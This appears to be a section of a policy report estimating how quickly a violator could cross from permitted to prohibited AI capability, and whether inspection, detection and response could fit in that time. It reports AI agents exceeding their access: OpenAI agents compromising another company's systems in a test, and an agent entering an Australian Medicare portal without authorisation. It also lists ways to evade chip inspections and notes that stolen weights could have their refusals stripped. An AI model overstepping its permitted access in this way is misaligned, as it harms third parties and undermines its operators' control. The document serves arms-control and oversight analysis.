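The gap between OpenAI's High and Critical cybersecurity levels is the closest example of a buffer zone that a developer has crossed. OpenAI counts a model as High if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex and stealthy intrusions. A Critical model can find and exploit such flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI first treated a newly launched model as High on 5 February 2026 (*GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, 2026). It made its first Critical designation, for Astra, 208 days later, on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

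Neither date shows when a model gained the ability. In February OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but could not rule it out. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* had placed GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous model, below High, and Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an outside assessment, found the two models materially similar. GPT-5.3-Codex did not complete any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. If it was below High, OpenAI crossed the buffer in less than 208 days. If it was High, the crossing may have taken longer, because OpenAI must have had the model for some time before launch.

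A fairer comparison uses the same standard of evidence at both ends of the interval. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had said the same of GPT-5.3-Codex and the High level 183 days earlier. This interval may include deliberate delay, since OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents had compromised another company's systems during a test.

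Scores on individual tests have jumped in less time. On capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit planted security flaws, GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Irregular's results for a later and presumably stronger model suggest that a test score can rise quickly without a matching change in real attacks.

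Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, suggest that capabilities can change within a single model. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement by Anthropic's new model in simulations of multi-step attacks. AISI then received a later version, or checkpoint, of the same model. In May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

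The two reports appeared about a month apart, but AISI does not say how much training separated the checkpoints. The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. The result still matters for an agreement, because a rule requiring new tests only when a developer launched a new model would have missed the change.

AISI also found that results depended on how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model could process and produce during an attempt. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in the simulations and thought that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. A model just below the prohibited level might therefore cross it if allowed more tokens, without further training.

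AISI also measures the length of cyber task, in expert working time, that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded that trend too. If a prohibited model could handle tasks four times as long as a warning-level one, going from the warning level to the prohibited level would take two doublings, or 16 months on the first estimate and about nine on the second. AISI cautions that its tests include few of the longest tasks and that several of its recent results are at the limit of what the tests can measure.

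The lag between closed and open-weight models is a different kind of interval. Edwards and Emberson, of Epoch AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks and builds on the scale by Ho and colleagues. An earlier Epoch AI estimate had put the lag at three months and 7 points. The lag also varies by task. It was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

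The four-month lag measures how far open models trail closed ones. It isn't a conversion time, because developers of open models don't wait for a closed model to appear before they begin their own. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and AISI had tested GPT-5.5 by May 2026, so OpenAI may have taken as long as nine months to gain about as many points. Epoch AI also reports the sceptics' observation that GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The two companies reached a similar level within weeks of each other, but this doesn't show that either could have risen from a lower level that quickly.

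### Why the usual pace is not the minimum

Companies developing models in the open have no reason to cross a buffer as fast as possible. They work on many abilities at once, share their chips between research and customers, and hold finished models back for testing or commercial reasons. They also have to discover methods as they go, whereas conversion times are estimated for a violator that already has a method. A government that wanted only the ability to carry out cyberattacks could use its whole cluster for that.

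An observed interval can therefore serve as an upper limit on conversion time, but only for a developer with the same starting model and resources. If OpenAI took 208 days to get from High to Critical while pursuing other aims, it could presumably have done it in that time or less had it prepared and worked on nothing else, but we can't tell from the interval how much less.

A weaker developer could take longer than the interval. A company with a twentieth of the chips might need years for the same step, and a secret project might also have to hire from a smaller pool of researchers and avoid buying equipment that would attract attention. Inspectors could safely assume the longer time only if they knew that the violator was weak and that nobody had given it a better model or method.

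### Estimates by starting point

The table below gives this report's own estimates, not an official standard or a published forecast. They assume a cluster of 16,000 to 100,000 chips and a prohibited model that would take 10^26 operations to train from scratch.

| Starting point | Possible conversion time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A model with the capability, behind restrictions | None to a few days | OpenAI offers different levels of access to one model; some fine-tuning costs under 1% of training |
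| A model just short of the capability | Hours to about three months | AISI's results with larger budgets and a newer checkpoint; no timed attempt |
| An older model plus a cluster | Weeks to about six months | OpenAI's 183 to 208 days as a check on the upper end; none for the lower end |
| Chips alone | One to six months, plus post-training | Training arithmetic; no timed attempt |

Astra illustrates the first row. OpenAI's published cybersecurity results come from a version with fewer restrictions than the default one. Most users get a model that has the same underlying ability but refuses harmful requests, with classifiers that block others. OpenAI can use that ability without a training run. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers, and might need only light further training to weaken the refusals. An agreement that forbids anyone to hold the capability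 would already count such a model as prohibited, if inspectors tested the unrestricted version.

The second range is the least certain. Its lower end is the time needed to run a model with a larger budget or a ready-made harness. Its upper end, three months, is a judgement based on how much individual test scores have risen in that time. A model that seems just short of the prohibited level may be further away if it lacks a skill that neither tools nor a little more training can supply. It may also have the capability already, if the testers elicited it poorly.

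For the third row, the ECI gives a rough idea of the distance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model gains about 6.5 ECI points when effective compute rises by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). On that estimate, the 8-point gap between open and closed models corresponds to about 3.4 times as much effective compute. To close the gap with a new model, a developer using the same methods would need a training run about 3.4 times as large as the open model's. If the open model used 3 × 10^25 operations, the new run would need about 10^26, which would take 29 to 181 days on the assumed cluster.

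The developer could also improve the open model directly, which might be much faster, though there is no good evidence on how fast. In MIRI's highest estimate of catch-up progress, the training compute needed for a given capability halves every two months, which would reduce it by a factor of 3.4 in about three and a half months. But that estimate describes a trend across the whole industry, so it does not show how fast one team could improve one model.

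The owner of an older model can always ignore it and train from scratch, so for the same cluster and prohibited level, the conversion time in the third row cannot be longer than the time in the fourth.

### When models help with the research

A model close to the prohibited level might help build its successor. If so, the last part of the buffer zone could take less time to cross than the first, and a buffer that lasted six months this year might be shorter next year.

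A violator that has tested its method has already done most of its research, so help from a model mainly shortens the preparation time, which is not part of the conversion time, *C*. Models can still shorten *C* by finding methods that need fewer operations and by speeding up the human work that remains during a run, such as finding faults and deciding what to train next.

If a fraction *f* of the conversion time consists of such work, and a model makes the work *a* times as fast, the new conversion time is

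*C*′ = *C* × (1 − *f* + *f*/*a*).

For illustration, if a 200-day conversion is half human work and half computation, a model that makes the human work four times as fast would shorten the conversion to 125 days. Even if the human work took no time, the computation would still take 100 days. Only a better method or more chips could shorten the computation.

Cunningham and colleagues studied whether this kind of help could make AI progress speed up by itself, with no growth in the number of researchers or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it requires

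*r* × *h* × *k* > 1,

where *r* is the return to research, measured as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, *h* is the proportional rise in research effort for each additional ECI point, and *k* is the 6.5 points mentioned above. Efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1. The condition then holds if each ECI point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

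Cunningham and colleagues' best estimate of the actual increase in productivity is about 9 per cent per ECI point. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 ECI points since its coding agent came out in February 2025. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

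This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise *r* to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent figure. But technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points is about 4 per cent per point, below both thresholds. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

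In any case, the threshold is stricter than an agreement needs. It assumes that the numbers of people and chips stay constant, but AI companies have been adding both. The time needed to cross a buffer can therefore shrink for years even if the threshold is never met.

### What the developers' own data show

In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The sharpest rise began in late July. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, guesses that staff had just gained access to Astra.

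These figures measure use, which can rise because the models have become cheaper or because managers encourage staff to use them. They show that researchers find the models worth running, but they don't show how much sooner the next model will arrive.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes two results that are closer to output, though both come from a company assessing its own product. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at points where a project could take different directions. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. The second result is more informative because research depends on choosing what to try, whereas much of the additional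 code may have been unnecessary.

Independent tests show more modest results. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made this training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and each further 1 per cent took a person roughly 16 hours. With budgets of up to $10,000, the models made only small contributions. Developers' own tests are partly consistent with this. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

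*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones first. The agent could then produce a burst of progress that fades when only the difficult improvements remain. But a burst may be all that a violator needs. If the buffer is a factor of four in effective compute, a burst that stalls at a factor of ten would still cross it.

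Chips may limit the benefit of automated research more reliably. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside its final training runs. If better ideas need more experiments, a company with automated researchers but few chips will have to wait for results. The paper's appendix also includes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they advance beyond what the available training compute can support. Insofar as AI works like this, a cap on chips would keep protecting the buffer even after models had taken over much of the research.

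The conversion time also depends on the kind of capability. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is most plausible where a computer can check answers quickly, as in software and mathematics. Cyberattacks on a test network mostly fit this description, since the attack either works or fails. Progress on capabilities that people have to verify in a laboratory or in the field would probably accelerate less. An agreement with several red lines might therefore need a different conversion time for each, and might have to revise the one for cyberattacks most often.

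In a METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8 per cent. At triple the growth rate, developers would cross any fixed buffer in effective compute in a third of the time, so even an 8 per cent chance is high enough to affect the choice of a warning level. The forecasts predate the surge in AI use at OpenAI and Anthropic.

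### How wide the uncertainty is

Each of the IAEA's ranges for conversion time spans at most a factor of four. The range for a model just short of a prohibited capability runs from hours to about three months, a factor of several hundred.

Even the training time alone is hard to estimate. If experts can estimate the number of operations needed to train a prohibited model only to within a factor of ten either way, *F* lies between 10^25 and 10^27. The run could then take anywhere from about three days, with 100,000 chips and the lower figure, to nearly five years, with 16,000 chips and the higher one. Inspectors can narrow this range by a factor of about six by counting chips, but a factor of 100 remains because the amount of computation the capability requires is uncertain.

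More data on ordinary development would narrow the range only a little, because none of the observed intervals comes from a prepared team trying to cross a buffer quickly. A timed trial would be better evidence. A laboratory could give a team a capable model, a cluster of known size and a tested method, then measure how long the team took to add a harmless skill the model lacked. Cochran had one such measurement for uranium metal, from the Los Alamos episode, and it agreed with the IAEA's figure. A single AI trial would give only an upper limit for one skill and one team, but it would at least measure conversion time, which the agreement has to estimate.

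## Whether detection and response would fit within the AI interval

Governments that cannot measure the AI conversion time could still set the warning level low enough to leave a wide margin. A September 2026 proposal, published shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, takes this approach to a pause in AI development. It borrows the idea of breakout time from the 2015 Iran agreement and applies it to the time a violator would need to get from the best permitted model to a gravely dangerous one.

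### A ceiling defined by time

Under the proposal, governments would set the permitted ceiling at a level from which a skilled, well-resourced team would need two to three years to reach dangerous capability. "Dangerous" means that an AI system could improve itself without human help, or could enable someone to carry out a biological attack. The proposal aims for a true interval of at least one year, because large institutions react slowly, and sets a longer target because the estimate may be wrong.

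The main premise is that AI progress speeds up as models help to build their successors. Going from 80 to 100 per cent of the way to danger would then take less time than going from 60 to 80. A model could be harmless and still be too advanced to permit, because a violator could cover the remaining distance before anyone noticed. Work by Cunningham and colleagues supports the idea that progress speeds up in this way, but leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

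The safety margin is probably too small. An estimate of three years still leaves one year if it is too high by a factor of three, but experts may know the number of operations needed for a prohibited model only to within a factor of ten either way. To be confident of having one year despite a tenfold error, governments would need a central estimate of ten years.

The proposal also treats chips and capability as partly interchangeable. A more capable model under a strict chip limit could leave the same interval as a less capable model with twice as many chips. This works for training from scratch, since 4,000 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^26 operations at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier. But the same chips could give an existing model another 10^24 operations of training in about a week, so a chip limit offers much less protection if the permitted model is already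 close to the red line.

For this reason, the proposal would have companies destroy the weights of their most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. That would set a violator back only as far as the best open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. The proposal estimates that these models are six to eight months behind the leading closed models and that self-improving AI is one to two years away at the current pace, for a total of 18 to 32 months. With Epoch AI's more recent estimate of a four-month lag, the total is 16 to 28 months. Both ranges start below two years, and a violator in a hurry might move faster than the current pace. Strict chip limits would have to provide the rest of the interval.

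### When a method leaks

If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority overseeing the pause could lower the ceiling and order the destruction of previously lawful models. If someone released the weights of a model above the ceiling, the authority could reduce the number of chips anyone may hold.

The reasoning is sound, since a method that halves the computation needed for a training run also halves the time it takes on a given cluster. Halving the maximum permitted cluster size would restore the interval. But a violator could use the method the day it leaked, while the authority would still have to agree on the new limit and check that developers had complied. The original margin has to cover that delay. Checking that a developer had destroyed its weights would be especially hard, because the developer could keep a copy.

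The authority would also need to know that methods had improved. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest lowering a compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on broad tests with less computation than before, and giving regulators the power to make such changes quickly. The tests could catch a published improvement, but a violator that kept its method secret would not submit its model for testing. Governments might therefore want to monitor research as well as training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to do so, some aimed at covert projects and others at declared organisations.

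### Uranium enrichment is not linear either

The proposal argues that an AI interval is harder to predict than a nuclear one because every pound of enriched uranium takes the same work to produce, while each advance in AI makes the next one faster. The claim about uranium is correct when the enrichment level is fixed. Producing twice as much uranium then takes twice as much separative work, and the first 25 pounds do not help a plant produce the next 25.

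The breakout calculations showed that when uranium is enriched to only 4 per cent, about two-thirds of the work needed to make it weapon-grade has already been done. A permitted material can therefore be useless in a weapon and still be most of the way to weapon-grade. The proposal raises a very similar concern about permitted models.

The more important difference is that engineers can calculate how much work remains to enrich a sample of uranium to weapons grade, and enriching it does not make the centrifuges any faster. An AI model may speed up the work on its successor, and nobody has a reliable formula for how much work remains. The mistake about uranium therefore weakens the proposal only slightly. Correcting it makes the Iran agreement a better precedent for a low ceiling, but a worse guide to how accurately anyone could choose one for AI.

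### How inspectors might notice a breach

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect an unauthorised training run or data centre. Governments could use some of them, such as satellites, without the suspected state's permission. Others require special features in its chips or access to its sites. The table groups the main methods and adds possible ways to evade inspections and chip registers.

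| Channel | What it might reveal | How a violator might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Cooling equipment and heat at a large site | Build underground or release the heat into water |
| Power data | High, steady demand | Disguise the demand or build inside a power plant |
| Customs and financial records | Unexplained purchases of chips | Use shell companies, older chips or local production |
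| Whistleblowers | What a project is for | Keep the staff small and isolated |
| Inspections | Missing chips, false training records | Move the work to an undeclared site |
| Chip registers and tracking | Chips that leave their declared location | Tamper with the chips or use unregistered ones |

The channels also differ in how early they could give a warning. Customs officers might notice a suspicious shipment before training begins. Power data can reveal a cluster only once it is running, and an audit of training records may come after the model is finished.

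Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes the best-known early scheme for declared clusters. Software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a record of each training run, detailed enough for inspectors to check that the snapshots came from that run. Inspectors also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can assemble a large unregistered cluster. They examine a random sample of the chips.

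In one worked example, inspectors detect a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end. That may be soon enough to punish a company for breaking a domestic rule. But under an agreement that forbids the model itself, the developer would already have the model by then and could have copied it.

Newer schemes rely more on continuous monitoring. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed inspection rules in 33 arms-control treaties. They found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other directly. For AI, they also recommend relying first on remote monitoring, using continuous data on power and computing, with visits to follow up anomalies.

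Most of the necessary equipment is not ready. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by researchers at Oxford, it could be possible to verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One of the paper's schemes needs purpose-built verification hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides trust to analyse the results without exposing secrets. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends building test sites and a fully verifiable data centre.

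Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for immature technology. For example, an inspector in a data centre may not need a tamper-proof chip to confirm that the machines are switched off. However, someone must have the authority to send the inspector. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 IAEA tools and rated a confidential inventory of data-centre hardware as hard to introduce soon, because no international body could require it. A shared database of public information looked much easier to introduce, since researchers could build it.

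### Finding clusters that nobody declared

Inspections of declared sites cannot find a secret cluster elsewhere, and Iraq showed how serious this gap can be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that hidden clusters are the first part of the problem to become unmanageable as dangerous training needs fewer chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to their owners and had located the facilities that housed about 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A large secret cluster therefore could not be ruled out from public records, though this doesn't mean that anyone has hidden a million chips.

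Satellite detection works well for data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s. A site that large needs unusually large cooling equipment for its floor area. The coolers at a 1,000-chip site resemble those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below. The boundary rests on that single analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But it also assumes that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a deliberately concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

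Ten thousand H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 289 days, or add 10^24 operations to an existing model's training in about three days. The draft treaty by MIRI researchers would require monitoring of clusters of 16 or more H100s. That threshold is more than 600 times smaller than the smallest cluster satellites can reliably find, so clusters between the two sizes would have to be detected by other means.

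Satellite images are still useful for checking what companies report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee with public announcements and found inconsistencies. It warns against relying only on official construction timelines and permits.

The nuclear record suggests that secret sites usually come to light through intelligence. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the IAEA had investigated undeclared facilities in four states. It began the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on tips too, and could not plan when they would arrive.

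### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Baker also estimated how many declared chips inspectors would need to check. If there are 2.5 billion AI chips and a serious violation uses 10,000 of them for a year, a randomly chosen chip has a 1 in 250,000 chance of being part of the violation. By the same reasoning as for cans of plutonium, inspectors would need to check about 580,000 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of detection. If the violation used 100,000 chips, they would need to check about 58,000.

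Baker compares the number of AI checks with the IAEA's workload. The IAEA verified about 25,000 seals a year and, on a rough estimate, examined another 140,000 items during inventories. The number of AI checks would be between about a third and three and a half times that total. Baker calls these back-of-the-envelope figures, but they suggest that sampling would be feasible.

The figure of 2.5 billion was deliberately high. With the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten report, inspectors would need far fewer checks.

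| Chips in the violation | Checks if there are 2.5 billion chips | Checks if there are 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 58,000 | 460 |
| 10,000 | 580,000 | 4,700 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 million | 47,000 |
| 16 | 360 million | 2.9 million |

These numbers assume that inspectors have a complete register and choose from it at random. If the violator's chips were never on the register, no number of checks would find them. The calculation also assumes that inspectors always detect the violation when they check a chip involved in it. They can easily tell that a chip is missing, but they need a trustworthy log to find out what a chip that is still in place has computed. Baker lists secure and private methods for doing this among the main preparations still needed.

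Sampling could also detect a violation too late. Baker's target is a 90 per cent chance of detection over a year. If inspectors spread the checks evenly over that year, they would have only about a 17 per cent chance of detecting a violation in its first month and 44 per cent in its first three. To have a 90 per cent chance every month, they would have to repeat the full sample twelve times a year. With today's stock of chips and a violation using 10,000 of them, that means about 56,000 checks a year. This still seems manageable, but monthly sampling would not help against a violation that takes a week.

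### A time budget

Detection, confirmation and response must together take less time than the conversion. For AI, it helps to divide the response into a decision and an action, because different people are responsible for each. Inspectors may confirm a breach in two weeks, but governments then have to agree on what to do, and someone has to carry it out.

The following budget is illustrative. It compares a declared cluster under continuous monitoring with a hidden cluster that inspectors learn about from a tip.

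| Stage | Declared cluster | Hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 180 days |
| Confirmation | 14 days | 60 days |
| Decision | 30 days | 60 days |
| Action | 2 days | 30 days |
| Total | 53 days | 330 days |

On these figures, governments could stop a declared cluster of 16,000 chips before it finished training a 10^26-operation model from scratch, which would take about 181 days. They would be too late to stop a cluster of 100,000 chips, which would need only 29 days. They would act against the hidden cluster about a month before the proposed one-year minimum ended. But a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish the same training run about six weeks before governments acted.

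It is harder to detect and respond in time when an existing model is being improved, because a model just short of the prohibited capability might reach it in hours or take up to about three months. The 53 days needed for the declared cluster would be short enough only in the upper part of that range, and the 330 days needed for the hidden cluster would always be too long. Detection and response are therefore realistic only if permitted models, including those with published weights, stay well below the prohibited level and large clusters are few or closely watched.

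Governments might gain some time by detecting a violation before the conversion starts. If customs officers trace a missing shipment of chips while the cluster is still under construction, the interval has not yet begun. Planners should not count on this, because a violator may have collected its chips before the agreement began.

Arms control has often moved slowly. According to Baker, the United States accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty about five years after Russia began developing a banned missile. The missile's test programme apparently had two years left, so the accusation still came before Russia had gained a large advantage. An AI violator might need only months to gain such an advantage.

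The decision could be faster if it depended less on one state's willingness to accuse another. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but no member had ever done so, according to a 2021 source cited in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically. That would shorten the wait for an inspection, though governments would still have to decide how to respond to its findings.

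Acting against a declared data centre may be the easiest stage because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, an operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point. Cutting the power stops the training but cannot remove copies of the weights that have already left the site. Governments might need police, sanctions or force against a hidden cluster. The September proposal allows for attacks on a violator's data centres but does not discuss them, and Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection. Governments therefore have much better advice on finding a violation than on ending one within a deadline.

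### Eighty-four days in Australia

A 2026 incident shows how long the early stages can take even when nobody is trying to build a prohibited model. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a public inbox, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

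This was a security incident rather than a treaty breach, with no inspectorate watching and no agreement setting a deadline for reporting. OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records. The dates are useful because they separate stages that a time budget might otherwise combine.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
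| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity during a review | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the responsible agency | 84 |
| 11 September | Someone at the agency reads the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency informs Australia's cyber security authorities | 89 |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details | 96 |

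The longest delay came before OpenAI discovered the access, which it did only when it reviewed older activity after the Hugging Face incident in July. The government's own systems did not detect it either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted an investigation to find out why.

The next delay, of almost four weeks, came from OpenAI's choice to wait for confirmation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI had intended to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and later said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting gives an investigator time to establish the facts, but it leaves less time for others to respond. An AI agreement could require a short first notice within a day or two and a full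 report later.

The agency took another twelve days after the email to ask OpenAI for details. A treaty organisation with a staffed reporting line should be faster, but it might face a violator that hides the evidence, which OpenAI had no treaty-related reason to do. The 84 days are one example of a reporting delay, so they should not become the standard estimate for an agreement.

### When better monitoring creates new doubts

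Faster detection requires more detailed and frequent information about what data centres are doing. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley argues that this could make an agreement harder to reach. Daley considers a deal in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size. To check compliance, each side might ask for data on the other's chips, networks and workloads. The same data could reveal how a company trains its models, which sites do military work and how quickly the country could expand its computing.

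Better analysis would help inspectors find violations, but it would also help them infer secrets from data that once seemed harmless. A state that feared this would share less, and its rival would be less sure that the state was complying. Opponents of the agreement could point to the remaining doubt and demand more access, which would increase the first state's fear of spying. Daley concludes that a technically better monitor might make agreement harder.

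Nuclear negotiators faced a similar choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Daley considers both numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

Daley suggests designing the monitoring so that it reveals whether a state is complying and as little else as possible. The inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. Recent work has reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says nobody has shown it would work across a whole agreement against a determined government. States could also have a trusted panel test possible ways to cheat, so that opponents could not treat every imagined loophole as equally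 serious.

Joint experiments before negotiations would give both sides a shared view of what the instruments can detect. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing and testing ideas later used to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but that work took two decades. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so similar work on AI would have to produce results much faster.

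Baker is more optimistic about secrecy. Nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their civil nuclear plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. If engineers can develop private and secure ways to inspect chips, Baker expects the remaining concerns to be no worse than those nuclear negotiators managed. This is a fair answer to the objection that states never reveal sensitive facts, but it is less convincing about inferences from stored data, because a state cannot know today what its rival's future AI systems will be able to learn from that data.

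Both writers' arguments depend on governments wanting an agreement. Daley notes that a state expecting a lasting advantage from its lead in AI would have little reason to give its rival early warning. Daley's example allows training to continue after a declaration, so it would need less intrusive checks than a ban on certain models.

A lower ceiling on permitted models could ease the conflict between fast detection and secrecy. If permitted models were two years from the prohibited level, inspectors could work with quarterly summaries instead of a live record of every chip, and could take a month to resolve a doubtful result. The parties would reveal less to each other but would have to give up stronger models that a higher ceiling would allow. A ceiling only weeks below the prohibited level would let them keep those models, but even constant monitoring might not leave enough time to respond.
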